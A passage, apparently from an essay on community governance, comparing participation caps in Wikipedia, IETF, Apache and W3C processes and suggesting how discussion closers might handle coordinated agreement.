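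The existing caps mostly avoid this problem because they apply to seats and formal votes, where someone has to count anyway. Wikipedia, the IETF and Apache also hold elections or formal votes, and could set a limit in advance without claiming that it measures anyone's independence. The W3C's instruction to its chairs suits ordinary discussions better, because a chair can weigh related participants' input without giving each one a number. Similarly, a closer could treat a high agreement score as a reason to ask twenty supporters where they got their information, and then record their answers.
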